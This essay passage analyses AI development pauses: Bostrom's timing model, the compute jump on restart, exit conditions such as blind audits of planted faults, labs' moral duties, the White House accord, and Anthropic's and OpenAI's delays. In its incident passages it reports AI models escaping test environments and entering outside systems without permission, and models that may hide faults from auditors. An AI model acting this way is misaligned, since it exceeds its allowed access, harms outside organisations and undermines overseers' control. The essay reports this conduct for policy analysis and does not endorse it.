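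A lab with more chips than its rival can pause for a while without falling behind, because chips speed up research. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if both started from the same level. At that speed, the American lab could pause for 47% of the time, or nearly six months a year, and still keep up.

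That calculation assumes the Chinese lab does all its own research. Parrack warns that China could erase much or all of the American lead overnight by stealing model weights, copying secret methods, or training its models on the outputs of American models. A lab that secures its weights and research can therefore pause for longer without losing its lead.

What the lead is supposed to protect also matters. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country must lead on, by how much and for how long. If the worry is that a careless Chinese lab will build a dangerous model first, the relevant lead is the few months between the two countries' best models. If the worry is military or economic power, the number of AI systems each country can run matters too. A one-year halt to frontier research would leave most of a nine-to-one advantage in place, as long as America kept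 building data centres.

The lead sets no limit on a pause that China joins, which is why Lifland's group considers an international agreement likely to be necessary.

### What delay costs

Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, people who would otherwise have lived will die during a long pause.

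In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to weigh the deaths that would occur during a pause against the danger of superintelligence. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation. It might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease eventually will. Waiting makes sense only if the surgeon's skill improves faster than the disease advances.

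Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. Under this assumption, human extinction is bad because it kills eight billion people, and the loss of future generations doesn't count.

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. People now have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful launch would reduce everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97%.

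The more useful model asks how long to wait. Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe if developers launch today, and g the share of the remaining risk that research removes each year. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before a launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The wait that gives people the longest expected lives is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)], where r = −ln(1 − g)

If the logarithm is zero or negative, the best choice is to launch at once. Take a starting risk of 20% and research that removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Then r is 0.1054, and

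t* = (1/0.1054) × ln(0.20 × 0.1304 / 0.0243) ≈ 0.67 years, or about eight months.

The wait is short because the gain from waiting is only slightly larger than the loss. At a risk of 20%, research removes about 2.1 percentage points of risk a year. In the same year 2.5% of people die, four-fifths of whom would have survived an immediate launch, a loss of about 2 points. Once the risk has fallen to 18.6%, waiting longer has no net benefit.

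The table gives Bostrom's results for some other assumptions.

| Risk if launched today | Research removes 10% of the risk a year | Research removes 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch at once | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Much of the dispute over length comes from people placing themselves at different points in this table. A person who starts at a 20% risk and thinks a year of research would halve it should want a pause of 2.6 years, slightly more than Amodei asks for. A person who starts at 80% and expects slow progress should want nearly 14 years. Both conclusions follow even though the model leaves out future generations.

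The best wait also depends on assumptions about what people value. In the eight-month case, valuing each later year of life 3% less than the one before raises the best wait to 2.6 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, launching at once is best. If people also value extra years less the more they already have, the best wait is 1.1 years.

In a further model, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have a system ready to launch, because they can then test the system itself. Research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years (3.6 months), then 25% for one year, then 5%. If such a system existed today with a 20% risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years, and with a 5% risk it would be 0.3 years. These pauses end exactly when the two fast phases end, so the recommended lengths mostly follow from the assumption about how long fast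 progress lasts.

Bostrom's practical conclusion is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards very capable AI and be ready to pause briefly before fully deploying it. He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

The eight-month answer is much less firm than it looks. Under Bostrom's equations, people now alive can expect to live 1,120 more years if developers launch at once, 1,121 if they wait eight months, and 1,094 if they wait five years. Waiting five years would shorten their expected remaining lives by a little over 2% but cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 12%. Anyone who gives even modest weight to future generations should prefer the five-year wait.

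If future people are given full weight, the main reason not to delay is that something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this background danger against the danger of launching. Suppose the background danger is 0.1% a year and a successful launch would end it. Replacing the 2.5% death rate in Bostrom's formula with 0.1%, and setting m₁ to zero, raises the best wait from eight months to 29 years. The 0.1% is only an illustration, but the background risk of extinction would have to be very high to bring the wait back down to months. Binder was nevertheless surprised by how easily a launch risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish actors would accept more.

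Readers commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected to its moral assumption. One argued that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Another said that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, which a count of healthy years leaves out. Bostrom replied that he studies the person-affecting view as only one part of a more complicated ethics. He added that people also care about their parents, who have less time to wait.

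Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, and in Bostrom's model older people gain more than the young from an early launch, but he fears AI will kill him before he reaches 65. That fear can be represented in the model as a higher starting risk, which makes the optimal wait longer.

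Better medicine would also reduce the number of people who die during a pause, which would justify a longer one. When Bostrom assumes that the death rate falls to its lowest level before the launch, the best pause for a system with a 50% risk grows from 1.3 years to 6.3. He doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is. Doctors and researchers could still use existing models during a pause at the frontier, so some of the medical progress he credits to superintelligence could continue without it.

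### The jump when work resumes

A pause could also make the restart more dangerous. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train frontier models had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. If labs agreed to stop training new frontier models for a year but kept buying chips and improving algorithms, the first run after the pause could use 4.5 times as much computing power as the largest run before it, at the midpoint of that estimate. If a year of better algorithms also made each unit of computing power three times as useful, the new run would be effectively 13.5 times as large.

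Without the pause, labs would have reached the same point on the same date, but gradually. With a new model every four months, each would have been about 2.4 times as large as the last. The pause gives researchers an extra year with the old models, but it doesn't delay the following year's models, and nobody gets to study or adapt to the ones in between.

The size of the jump depends on what continues during the pause.

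| What continues during a one-year pause | Growth in chips | Growth from algorithms | Effective size of the next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases and algorithm research | 4.5 | 3 | 13.5 |
| Chip purchases only | 4.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Algorithm research only | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These figures could be too high. Training runs grew so quickly partly because labs devoted more money and a larger share of their chips to each one. The world's AI computing power recently grew only 2.6-fold in a year. If training runs grew only that fast, the largest jump would be 7.8-fold instead of 13.5-fold. Labs with no better models to sell might also buy fewer chips. But if AI now helps researchers improve algorithms tenfold in a year instead of threefold, the jump would be 45-fold.

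A plateau caused by a chip shortage produces no such jump, because labs use each new chip as soon as it arrives. The only surprise might come from methods that barely help in small runs.

A plateau that ends with a new idea is different, because computing power may keep growing in the meantime. If it grew 2.6-fold a year for three years while labs lacked a way to use it well, the lab that found the missing idea could apply about 18 times as much as before, in addition to any gain from the idea itself. This assumes that investors keep paying for chips during the stall, which they might not. Many of the chips would also be busy serving customers, though a lab could switch them to training.

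Karnofsky's preferred global pause would stop labs from building more of the hardware most useful for large training runs, and from developing algorithms that make models generally more capable. This would shrink the jump in capabilities when the pause ends, but at great expense to chipmakers and their investors. Officials would also find it much harder to detect new algorithms than to count chip factories.

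A limit on the size of training runs would also become less effective over time. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, assumed in 2023 that the resources needed to build a catastrophically dangerous system would fall about threefold a year, or roughly a hundredfold over four years. Officials would have to keep lowering the limit, and eventually someone could exceed it using unmonitored equipment.

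Labs could instead resume in steps, for example by doubling the effective size of their largest run every three months and testing the result before going on. Their runs would then grow 16-fold a year. Chips and algorithms would keep improving in the meantime, however, and 16-fold growth is only slightly faster than the 13.5-fold annual trend, so labs would need about 15 years to use up the 13.5-fold backlog. They would therefore have to keep pacing themselves long after the pause, and throughout that time any lab could leap ahead by ignoring the limit.

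### Restarting from a worse position

The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in "Press Play To Continue" that even people mainly worried about catastrophe should oppose a pause, because work might resume in worse circumstances. According to *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a critical reply, Leicht thinks the present situation is unusually good because labs have few unused chips, several labs are competing, and liberal democracies control the supply chain. In his view, a pause would in effect replace this situation with a random one, and most of the alternatives are worse.

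According to the reply, a pause is meant to improve the situation, not to take another random draw. Its other objections are that competition between several labs encourages racing, and that control of the supply chain hardly matters if the race ends in extinction. It also treats the unused chips as a minor concern compared with the acceleration that will come when AI replaces human researchers. But AIs doing research need chips to run on and to test their ideas, so a stockpile would make that acceleration larger.

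Leicht accepted that the article had not fully developed the comparison with a random draw, and gave a more specific account. The industry depends on investors who expect rapid growth, and a pause might ruin some developers and send their chips to other uses. People would still know that advanced AI was possible, so they would look for other ways to build it, perhaps ways designed to escape notice. A government might lead the next attempt, which might begin outside America and might rely less on the multinational supply chain that now gives outsiders some control.

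This is a better argument against long pauses than against short ones. Investors can probably survive a three-month halt with a published end date, and three months is too short to invent a new way to build AI in secret. A ten-year pause could easily produce everything Leicht describes. Supporters of a long pause therefore need a plan for secret projects and for methods that use few chips, while supporters of a short one mainly need a plan for the jump.

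Leicht also predicts that political bargaining would produce a pause in only one country, without the export controls or limits on internal deployment that safety advocates want. The best-known American proposal, Sanders's bill, fits only part of that prediction. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* reports that the bill would also ban exports of AI chips to any country without similar protections, including China. But the bill targets the construction of data centres, so labs could keep training models in the ones they already have.

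### Five ways a pause could end

A fixed date is the easiest ending to agree on. Everyone knows when the pause will end, including investors, and it can't quietly become permanent. But it ends on that date whether or not researchers have learned anything, and labs can spend the pause preparing a large run to start as soon as it ends. The parties also need to decide what happens if they can't agree on an extension. If the pause lapses by default, any one of them can end it by refusing to renew, whereas if it continues by default, any one of them can prolong it, including a lab that is behind and wants to catch up.

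An exit condition makes the restart depend on what people have learned. In 2023, Shah argued for pauses that begin when a model crosses a threshold of danger on standard tests and end when its developer shows that the danger won't materialise. His example of a threshold was an AI agent completing 80% of the subtasks needed to copy itself and survive on its own, with 80% reliability. Shah thought more people would support this kind of pause than an immediate halt, since labs would not have to give up anything they were already doing. Like a surgical pause, it would also give researchers more capable models to study.

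Regulators could decide when to end the pause, taking account of evidence that nobody foresaw when it began. But they have more incentive to delay, because the public will blame them if they permit a disaster, while few people will notice a cure that arrives five years late. Bostrom fears that a short moratorium could become permanent, and thinks this more likely if the moratorium grows out of a political movement against AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. He also describes how a pause might drag on without anyone intending it, because each time the launch date comes round, the people in charge have reasons to postpone it.

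An agreement could also collapse because a party cheats, leaves, or wrongly accuses another of cheating. This is probably the worst ending, because labs would restart in a hurry with a year's worth of unused chips and no limit on how fast they used them. A pause by one leading lab ends more gently, since it expires when a competitor catches up.

Finally, a technical breakthrough could end a pause. A reliable method of alignment would remove the reason for waiting, while a method that let people train dangerous models on home computers would make the pause impossible to enforce.

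### Can anyone write a workable exit condition?

Critics of exit conditions suspect that every version is either so weak that labs will meet it immediately or so strict that they never will. The condition in Sanders's bill could prove too weak or too strict. Its moratorium would last until the United States enacted laws to curb the harmful effects of data centres, including laws to prevent job losses and share the wealth that AI companies generate. Congress could pass a feeble law on each subject, or fail to pass any for ten years, whether or not AI had become safer. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* also finds the bill's text more scattered than Sanders's statements about AI safety suggest.

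Conditions for starting a pause are easier to write than conditions for ending one. A single successful cyberattack in a test proves that a model can carry one out, but no number of harmless tests proves that it can't. A condition such as "the developer has shown that its next model cannot cause a catastrophe" is therefore impossible to meet, while "the developer has published a safety plan" is too easy.

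General pass-or-fail safety tests distinguish poorly between levels of risk. Bostrom models a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of catastrophe. A system with a 20% risk then passes 80% of the time, and one with a 10% risk passes 90%. A system would have to pass about 20 such tests in a row before the evidence favoured the lower risk by ten to one.

A more promising condition would rely on blind audits, in which one team plants faults in a lab's current model and another looks for them. If the auditors found at least 18 of 20 planted faults, the lab could train just one more model, at most twice the effective size of its last.

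Auditors who can find only half of all such faults have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of meeting this condition. Their chance rises to 21% if they can find 80% of the faults, and to 92% if they can find 95%. Anthropic's 2025 blind audit suggests that a high score is achievable, though it involved only one fault in one model.

The rules on retakes matter as much as the pass mark. Auditors who can find 80% of faults will probably fail their first attempt, but if they can try again every month with a new set of faults, they have a 94% chance of passing within a year. With only two attempts a year, the chance is 37%. A lab under commercial pressure would have an incentive to ask for more attempts, or for faults that are easier to find.

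Passing such a test would not prove that the model was safe, and the next model may be better at hiding its faults. So only one doubling would be allowed at a time, with the test repeated on each new model. Karnofsky imagined a similar series of small increases in scale with pauses between them, and thought it might plausibly last for decades.

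## What could oblige anyone during a pause, and what labs owe

An exit condition is useful only if labs maintain the pause until they meet the condition. A lab might do so because a law or contract requires it, or because ending the pause early would be wrong. These obligations differ in who can enforce them and how a lab can get out of them.

### Law, contract and morality

No American statute requires labs to pause, but some laws already govern what they do during a pause. Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If one of them committed to a pause in its framework, it would be legally bound to follow that commitment, though it could later change the framework if it published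 its reasons.

Courts can also make a company pay for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for this. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose a six-week delay would cut the chance of a $200 billion cyber-disaster by one percentage point. The delay would then prevent an expected loss of $2 billion, and a lab that could have delayed for less than that would be negligent if it went ahead. The $200 billion figure is in the range Amodei fears, but the one-point reduction is invented, and a court would struggle to estimate the real one.

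In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that complying with AI legislation should not shield companies from liability, and that liability alone cannot ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. A company can't pay out more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to discourage it from risking a catastrophe that would cost much more.

A contract binds only those who sign it, and a party can often get out by paying damages. Many of a lab's existing contracts make a pause more expensive, because labs order chips and electricity years ahead and have to pay for them even if they stop training. Directors also have duties to shareholders, but Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of other people the company affects. This gives the board legal room to choose a pause,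 but members of the public can't sue it for refusing one.

Moral obligations don't depend on a law or a signed agreement. People can enforce them only by criticizing, resigning or taking their business elsewhere, which is a serious weakness. They still matter here because most of the labs' commitments so far are voluntary.

### Four moral grounds

The simplest source of obligation during a pause is a promise. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that promises bind because of the assurance they give. If I deliberately lead you to expect that I will do something, knowing that you want to be sure of it, and we both understand this, then I have to do it unless you release me or I have a special justification. Labs that assured each other they would stop training would meet these conditions. A lab whose promise was conditional on its rivals stopping would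 be free to resume training if they resumed.

Another ground for obligation is that labs impose risks on people without their consent. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2003 that everyone has a right not to be exposed to danger by others. Without exceptions, this right would forbid driving, so Hansson allows a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Driving is allowed because nearly everyone benefits from roads, even though drivers endanger one another.

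The people a lab endangers have no say in whether it takes the risk, even if they also stand to gain from its work, for example through new medicines. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who read that can choose not to buy the shares, but everyone else faces the same danger and has no way to decline it.

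In 1955, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued for a principle of fair play, under which people who limit their own freedom by following shared rules have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. A lab that joined a pause but secretly kept training would benefit from the safety its rivals' restraint provided while taking their customers.

Robert Nozick objected to the principle of fair play in 1974 by imagining neighbours who take turns entertaining the street over loudspeakers. You have enjoyed listening for months, and now they say it is your turn. Nozick thinks you don't have to take it, because people can't put you under an obligation by giving you something you never asked for. A common reply is that fair play binds those who willingly accept a benefit, as a lab does when it joins a pause. But a lab that never joined can say it is like Nozick's listener. The argument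 from fair play is therefore weakest against developers outside the pause, who are the most likely to spoil it.

The last ground for obligation is being able to prevent harm without sacrificing too much. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Someone who walks past a shallow pond where a child is drowning should wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. Labs are well placed to prevent harm from AI because they have the models, the chips and the staff. They mostly dispute how much they would have to sacrifice. A lab that expects a pause to give the lead to a careless rival will say it would be sacrificing something just as important.

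### When nobody has agreed to anything

During a technical plateau, every lab is still trying to advance, so no lab has promised to pause and none can exploit the restraint of others.

| Ground | Agreed pause | Technical plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Having promised | Binds labs to the terms of the pause | Only promises made for other reasons still bind |
| Imposing risk without consent | Applies to existing models and to any secret work | Applies to existing models and to attempts at stronger ones |
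| Fair play | Binds labs that accept the benefit of others' restraint | Gives no reason to hold back, since nobody else is doing so |
| Preventing harm at acceptable cost | Applies, and shared restraint lowers the cost | Applies, though labs may have less money |

The duty not to endanger people remains almost as strong during a plateau. A model that can break into a hospital's computers is no safer after two years without a successor, and by then more people may have learned how to misuse it. A plateau could also end without warning, so a lab that waited for signs of progress before preparing its safeguards might be too late.

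The duty to prevent harm may even become easier to meet. If further capability experiments produce little progress, a lab gives up less when it moves some researchers to safety. But falling prices may leave the lab with less money for research of any kind.

A plateau therefore does not by itself oblige labs to stop looking for better methods. They still have to protect what they have built, tell people about its faults, and be careful with what they build next.

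### The White House accord

The argument that promises create obligations can be applied to a real agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's new official term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

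Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure their models don't hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
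3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The text leaves open whether the measures will become law, but the signatories committed to them either way.

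Trump told reporters the accord was "morally binding". It creates no new regulatory requirements, and a court would be unlikely to treat it as an ordinary contract. It might still have some indirect legal force. The US Federal Trade Commission has taken action against companies that broke their published privacy policies, on the grounds that they had deceived customers, and shareholders can sue over misleading statements that affect a company's value. Both kinds of claim are stronger when the statement at issue is specific and false than when it is a vague assurance.

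The signatories probably made the text morally binding when they signed it, though a president can't make it so just by saying it is. They made a public commitment after a series of alarming incidents, knowing that people wanted reassurance, which comes close to Scanlon's description of a promise. Trump could release them from a promise made only to him, but they were also reassuring the public and one another, and he can't waive the promise on everyone's behalf.

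The promise's requirements for an outside auditor and an independent board committee are fairly definite, since a company either has them or it doesn't. The internal controls are described so loosely that almost any monitoring might qualify. None of the four layers requires a company to slow down. The requirement to fix known problems comes closest to a duty to pause. If a board committee learned of a dangerous fault that staff could fix only by stopping a training run, the company would break its promise by letting the run continue.

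A Newsweek commentary, as summarised by Newsroom America, argues that morality is a poor way to regulate frontier AI. That is a fair complaint about enforcement, and an example appeared on the day of the signing. According to Basu, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, such warnings should have a route to the board committee, but nobody outside the company can make the committee act on them.

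Amodei called the accord only "a start". Its four layers don't settle what a lab should do during a pause, so arguments for more specific duties must rest on the other grounds or on promises labs have yet to make.

### Six duties and what they cost

**Stopping the covered work.** Alaga and Schuett would have a lab stop training and deploying any model that fails a dangerous-capability test, along with similar models. Lifland would pause all AI research and development. Under either proposal, the duty to stop has to include internal use, because a lab that withdrew its newest model from customers but kept using it to write research code could use the pause to get ahead. A lab loses a lot by stopping internal use because AI now does so much of the research. It loses less if it can go back to its previous model, since it then gives up only the newer model's advantage over the older one.

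**Moving staff and computing power to safety.** In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. OpenAI had promised that July to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to aligning superintelligence, over four years. Fortune reported in 2024 that the company had repeatedly turned down the responsible team's requests for chips, and OpenAI disbanded the team that May. The promise had no yearly schedule, so it was hard to say when OpenAI had broken it. A lab that meant to keep such a promise could publish the share it devotes to safety each quarter. Moving these resources would set back products and capability research, but much less in an agreed pause, when chips intended for larger models would otherwise be used less.

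**Securing the weights.** A 2024 report from RAND, an American research organisation, identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights. It described five levels of security and concluded that labs would probably need government help to reach the highest, which would protect against the most capable state hackers. Tighter security costs money and slows research, because fewer people can work freely with the weights. Labs have a duty to secure their weights even without an agreement, because a stolen model could do the same harm whether the lab has paused, hit a plateau or carried on.

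**Reporting incidents.** According to Mascellino, Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from test environments. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. A report can help other labs avoid the same mistake, but the lab that makes it risks embarrassment and lawsuits, and might show attackers a weakness. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others in aviation, and a pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty. A similar scheme could reduce the risks to labs of reporting minor failures, though confidentiality would be hard to justify when a model had attacked someone.

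**Labs should not stockpile improvements during a pause.** A lab that uses the pause to prepare to get far ahead when it ends benefits from other labs' restraint while undermining the reason for it. This is mainly a duty of fair play, so it hardly applies in a plateau. The halt to most work on algorithms that Karnofsky describes would limit stockpiling the most, but researchers would still have new ideas. Labs could at least record new methods where outside evaluators could see them, and agree on a limit for the first training run after the pause. The labs with the best ideas would lose the most from these rules, so they would have the most reason to hide their work.

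**Letting employees speak.** In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not to punish staff who go public after other routes have failed. A month earlier, Vox had reported that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned if they criticised the company, and OpenAI then dropped the restriction. Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping trade secrets, so the duty should cover information about risks and not every technical detail. During a pause, this may be the easiest of the six duties to meet and one of the most useful, because an employee can notice a secret project that no outsider would think to look for.

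### What Anthropic did in November

Anthropic has partly met several of these duties. On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay to the company's next pretraining run. The delay will last at least six weeks and is meant to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident, or credible concern about one, led to the decision. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

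Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that Anthropic had already tightened its internal security against theft and indefinitely moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most of them came from the teams that train and run models. At least 100 more people are now following them, including several senior leaders. It matters that the moves are indefinite, because a lab that moved people for only six weeks would gain little from them and could easily send them back to prepare the next run.

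The six-week delay applies to pretraining and, as Rojas notes, doesn't affect the models Anthropic already sells. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, instead describes it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

Anthropic also adopted its 14-day waiting period as an experiment. The rule covers only research meant to make future models more capable, so during the wait the company can still use a new frontier model for safety research and older models for any research. If a lab trained a new frontier model every four months, this rule would keep its newest model out of capability research about 12% of the time. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait.

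He calls a six-week delay "very substantial", and Anthropic could lose part of its lead because of it. But investors seem not to have minded. Nolan reports that the company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, because share prices move for many reasons, but it gives other boards less reason to assume that shareholders would punish a similar delay.

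The 14-day rule is unusually specific for a promise, so evaluators could catch Anthropic breaking it. But they would still have to rely on the company's judgment of which models advance the frontier and when training has finished. Anthropic can also end the rule without breaking its word, because the rule is an experiment.

### What OpenAI and the other labs have done

OpenAI has stopped more of its work than Anthropic, though mostly in response to its own accidents. It set out its plans in August, after the July attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra's cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes new safeguards, including more secure research environments, wider monitoring of models' written reasoning and more alignment research.

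Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports a further lapse in September, when one of the company's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. On 23 October it announced that it had resumed, after tightening security and barring internet access during frontier training. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the restart covered both reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's most advanced systems.

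That is the clearest recent example of a lab stopping internal use along with training. It also shows why a pause prompted by an incident isn't enough. In August, OpenAI had promised more secure research environments, but a model found a way out the following month.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman expects the shift towards safety to be costly but worthwhile, because it will maintain confidence in American companies. Altman also said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu notes that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so the delay didn't mean going without new money.

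The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman has taken staff through three pacing proposals that the industry has discussed. OpenAI published its own proposal on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but they also consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan in which labs would agree on these limits and have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

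Downes (2026) calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" in the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*. This is too harsh on the requirement for safeguards, which would put the burden of proof on the developer. But it is a reasonable reading of the rest, since the limits would be "evolving" and labs could keep raising them. OpenAI has so far proposed that everyone make a promise without itself promising to stop at a particular level, so nobody could accuse it of breaking its word by going further.

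Google, Meta and Musk's SpaceXAI are bound by the accord their leaders signed. None of them appears to have announced a delay like Anthropic's.

### Häggström and Mowshowitz on whether this is enough

Häggström calculates how little time the 14-day rule might add. If AI begins to improve itself and the developers lose control after six more generations of Claude, six 14-day waits would give humanity only 84 more days to live. He calls this optimistic because it assumes that nothing improves during the waits and that six generations remain. The estimate depends on his expectation of disaster, but anyone who shares that expectation has good reason to find 14 days inadequate.

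Häggström also disputes the principle behind Anthropic's offer. Amodei would like longer waits but won't impose them on Anthropic alone while its competitors carry on. Häggström thinks it obvious that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay or avoid doing so.

The two men appeal to different moral grounds. If a lab's duty is to prevent harm, it has to consider what its rivals would do, because stopping achieves little if a more reckless company builds the same system a month later. Rivals matter much less if the duty is to avoid endangering people without their consent, just as a driver can't excuse speeding through a crowd by saying the next driver would go faster.

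Bernard Williams described a similar conflict in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, receives a job offer from a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He objects to such weapons but learns that if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm. A person who counts only consequences would tell George to take the job. Williams thought this advice ignored the importance of George being the one who does the work.

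Amodei's defence of Anthropic resembles the case for taking the job. He argues that the company can make the total risk from AI lower than it would be without Anthropic, by showing that responsible practices work and getting its rivals to copy them. He calls this the "Race to the Top". He adds that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission.

But George only slightly slows a programme that would exist without him, whereas Anthropic may be speeding one up. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is racing towards both better safety practices and superintelligence, and drawing its rivals into both races. He also notes that Amodei concedes a company can influence others without being in first place, although less powerfully. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep much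 of its good influence.

Mowshowitz's objection is harder for Anthropic to answer than Häggström's, because Mowshowitz accepts that consequences matter and questions whether they favour the company. Amodei would need evidence that Anthropic's presence has done more to improve its rivals' safety than to speed them up. OpenAI's quick promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators supports him on safety, but nobody has a good measure of how much Anthropic has sped up its rivals. Mowshowitz also finds Anthropic's record mixed, with some costly decisions that served its mission and others that didn't.

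Outside pressure on Anthropic has grown too. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered at its headquarters on the day of its stock market debut to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, had declared that the company was not a safe AI lab.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Other critics suspect that Anthropic's caution is good for business. Regulatory capture happens when companies shape their industry's rules to suit themselves, often by making compliance too expensive for smaller rivals. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups. In September 2026, out of the same suspicion, he challenged the labs to slow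 down without waiting for the government.

EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* describes what the leading labs might gain from a slowdown. A voluntary one could delay stricter laws, such as Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller competitors, especially Chinese ones, from catching up. The labs could also use the time to earn back what they have spent on their existing models. If progress was about to stall anyway, a safety pause would be a convenient public explanation.

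Amodei replied to Sacks within days of the 2025 accusation. He pointed out that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He also said that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. His position on liability also counts against the accusation, because he opposes letting compliance protect companies from lawsuits, and a company trying to write rules in its own favour would probably ask for that protection.

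The November delay meets part of Sacks's challenge, because Anthropic acted before any law required it to. But it doesn't disprove the charge, since a company could accept a six-week delay to influence rules that would benefit it for years. The rise in Anthropic's shares also suggests that investors didn't see the delay as much of a sacrifice.

The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards for their own industry, with no requirement that smaller companies or the public take part. Sacks nevertheless praised them for "accepting responsibility". If capture is the worry, standards written by the six largest companies, which have the most to gain, need at least as much outside scrutiny as a law that spares small ones.

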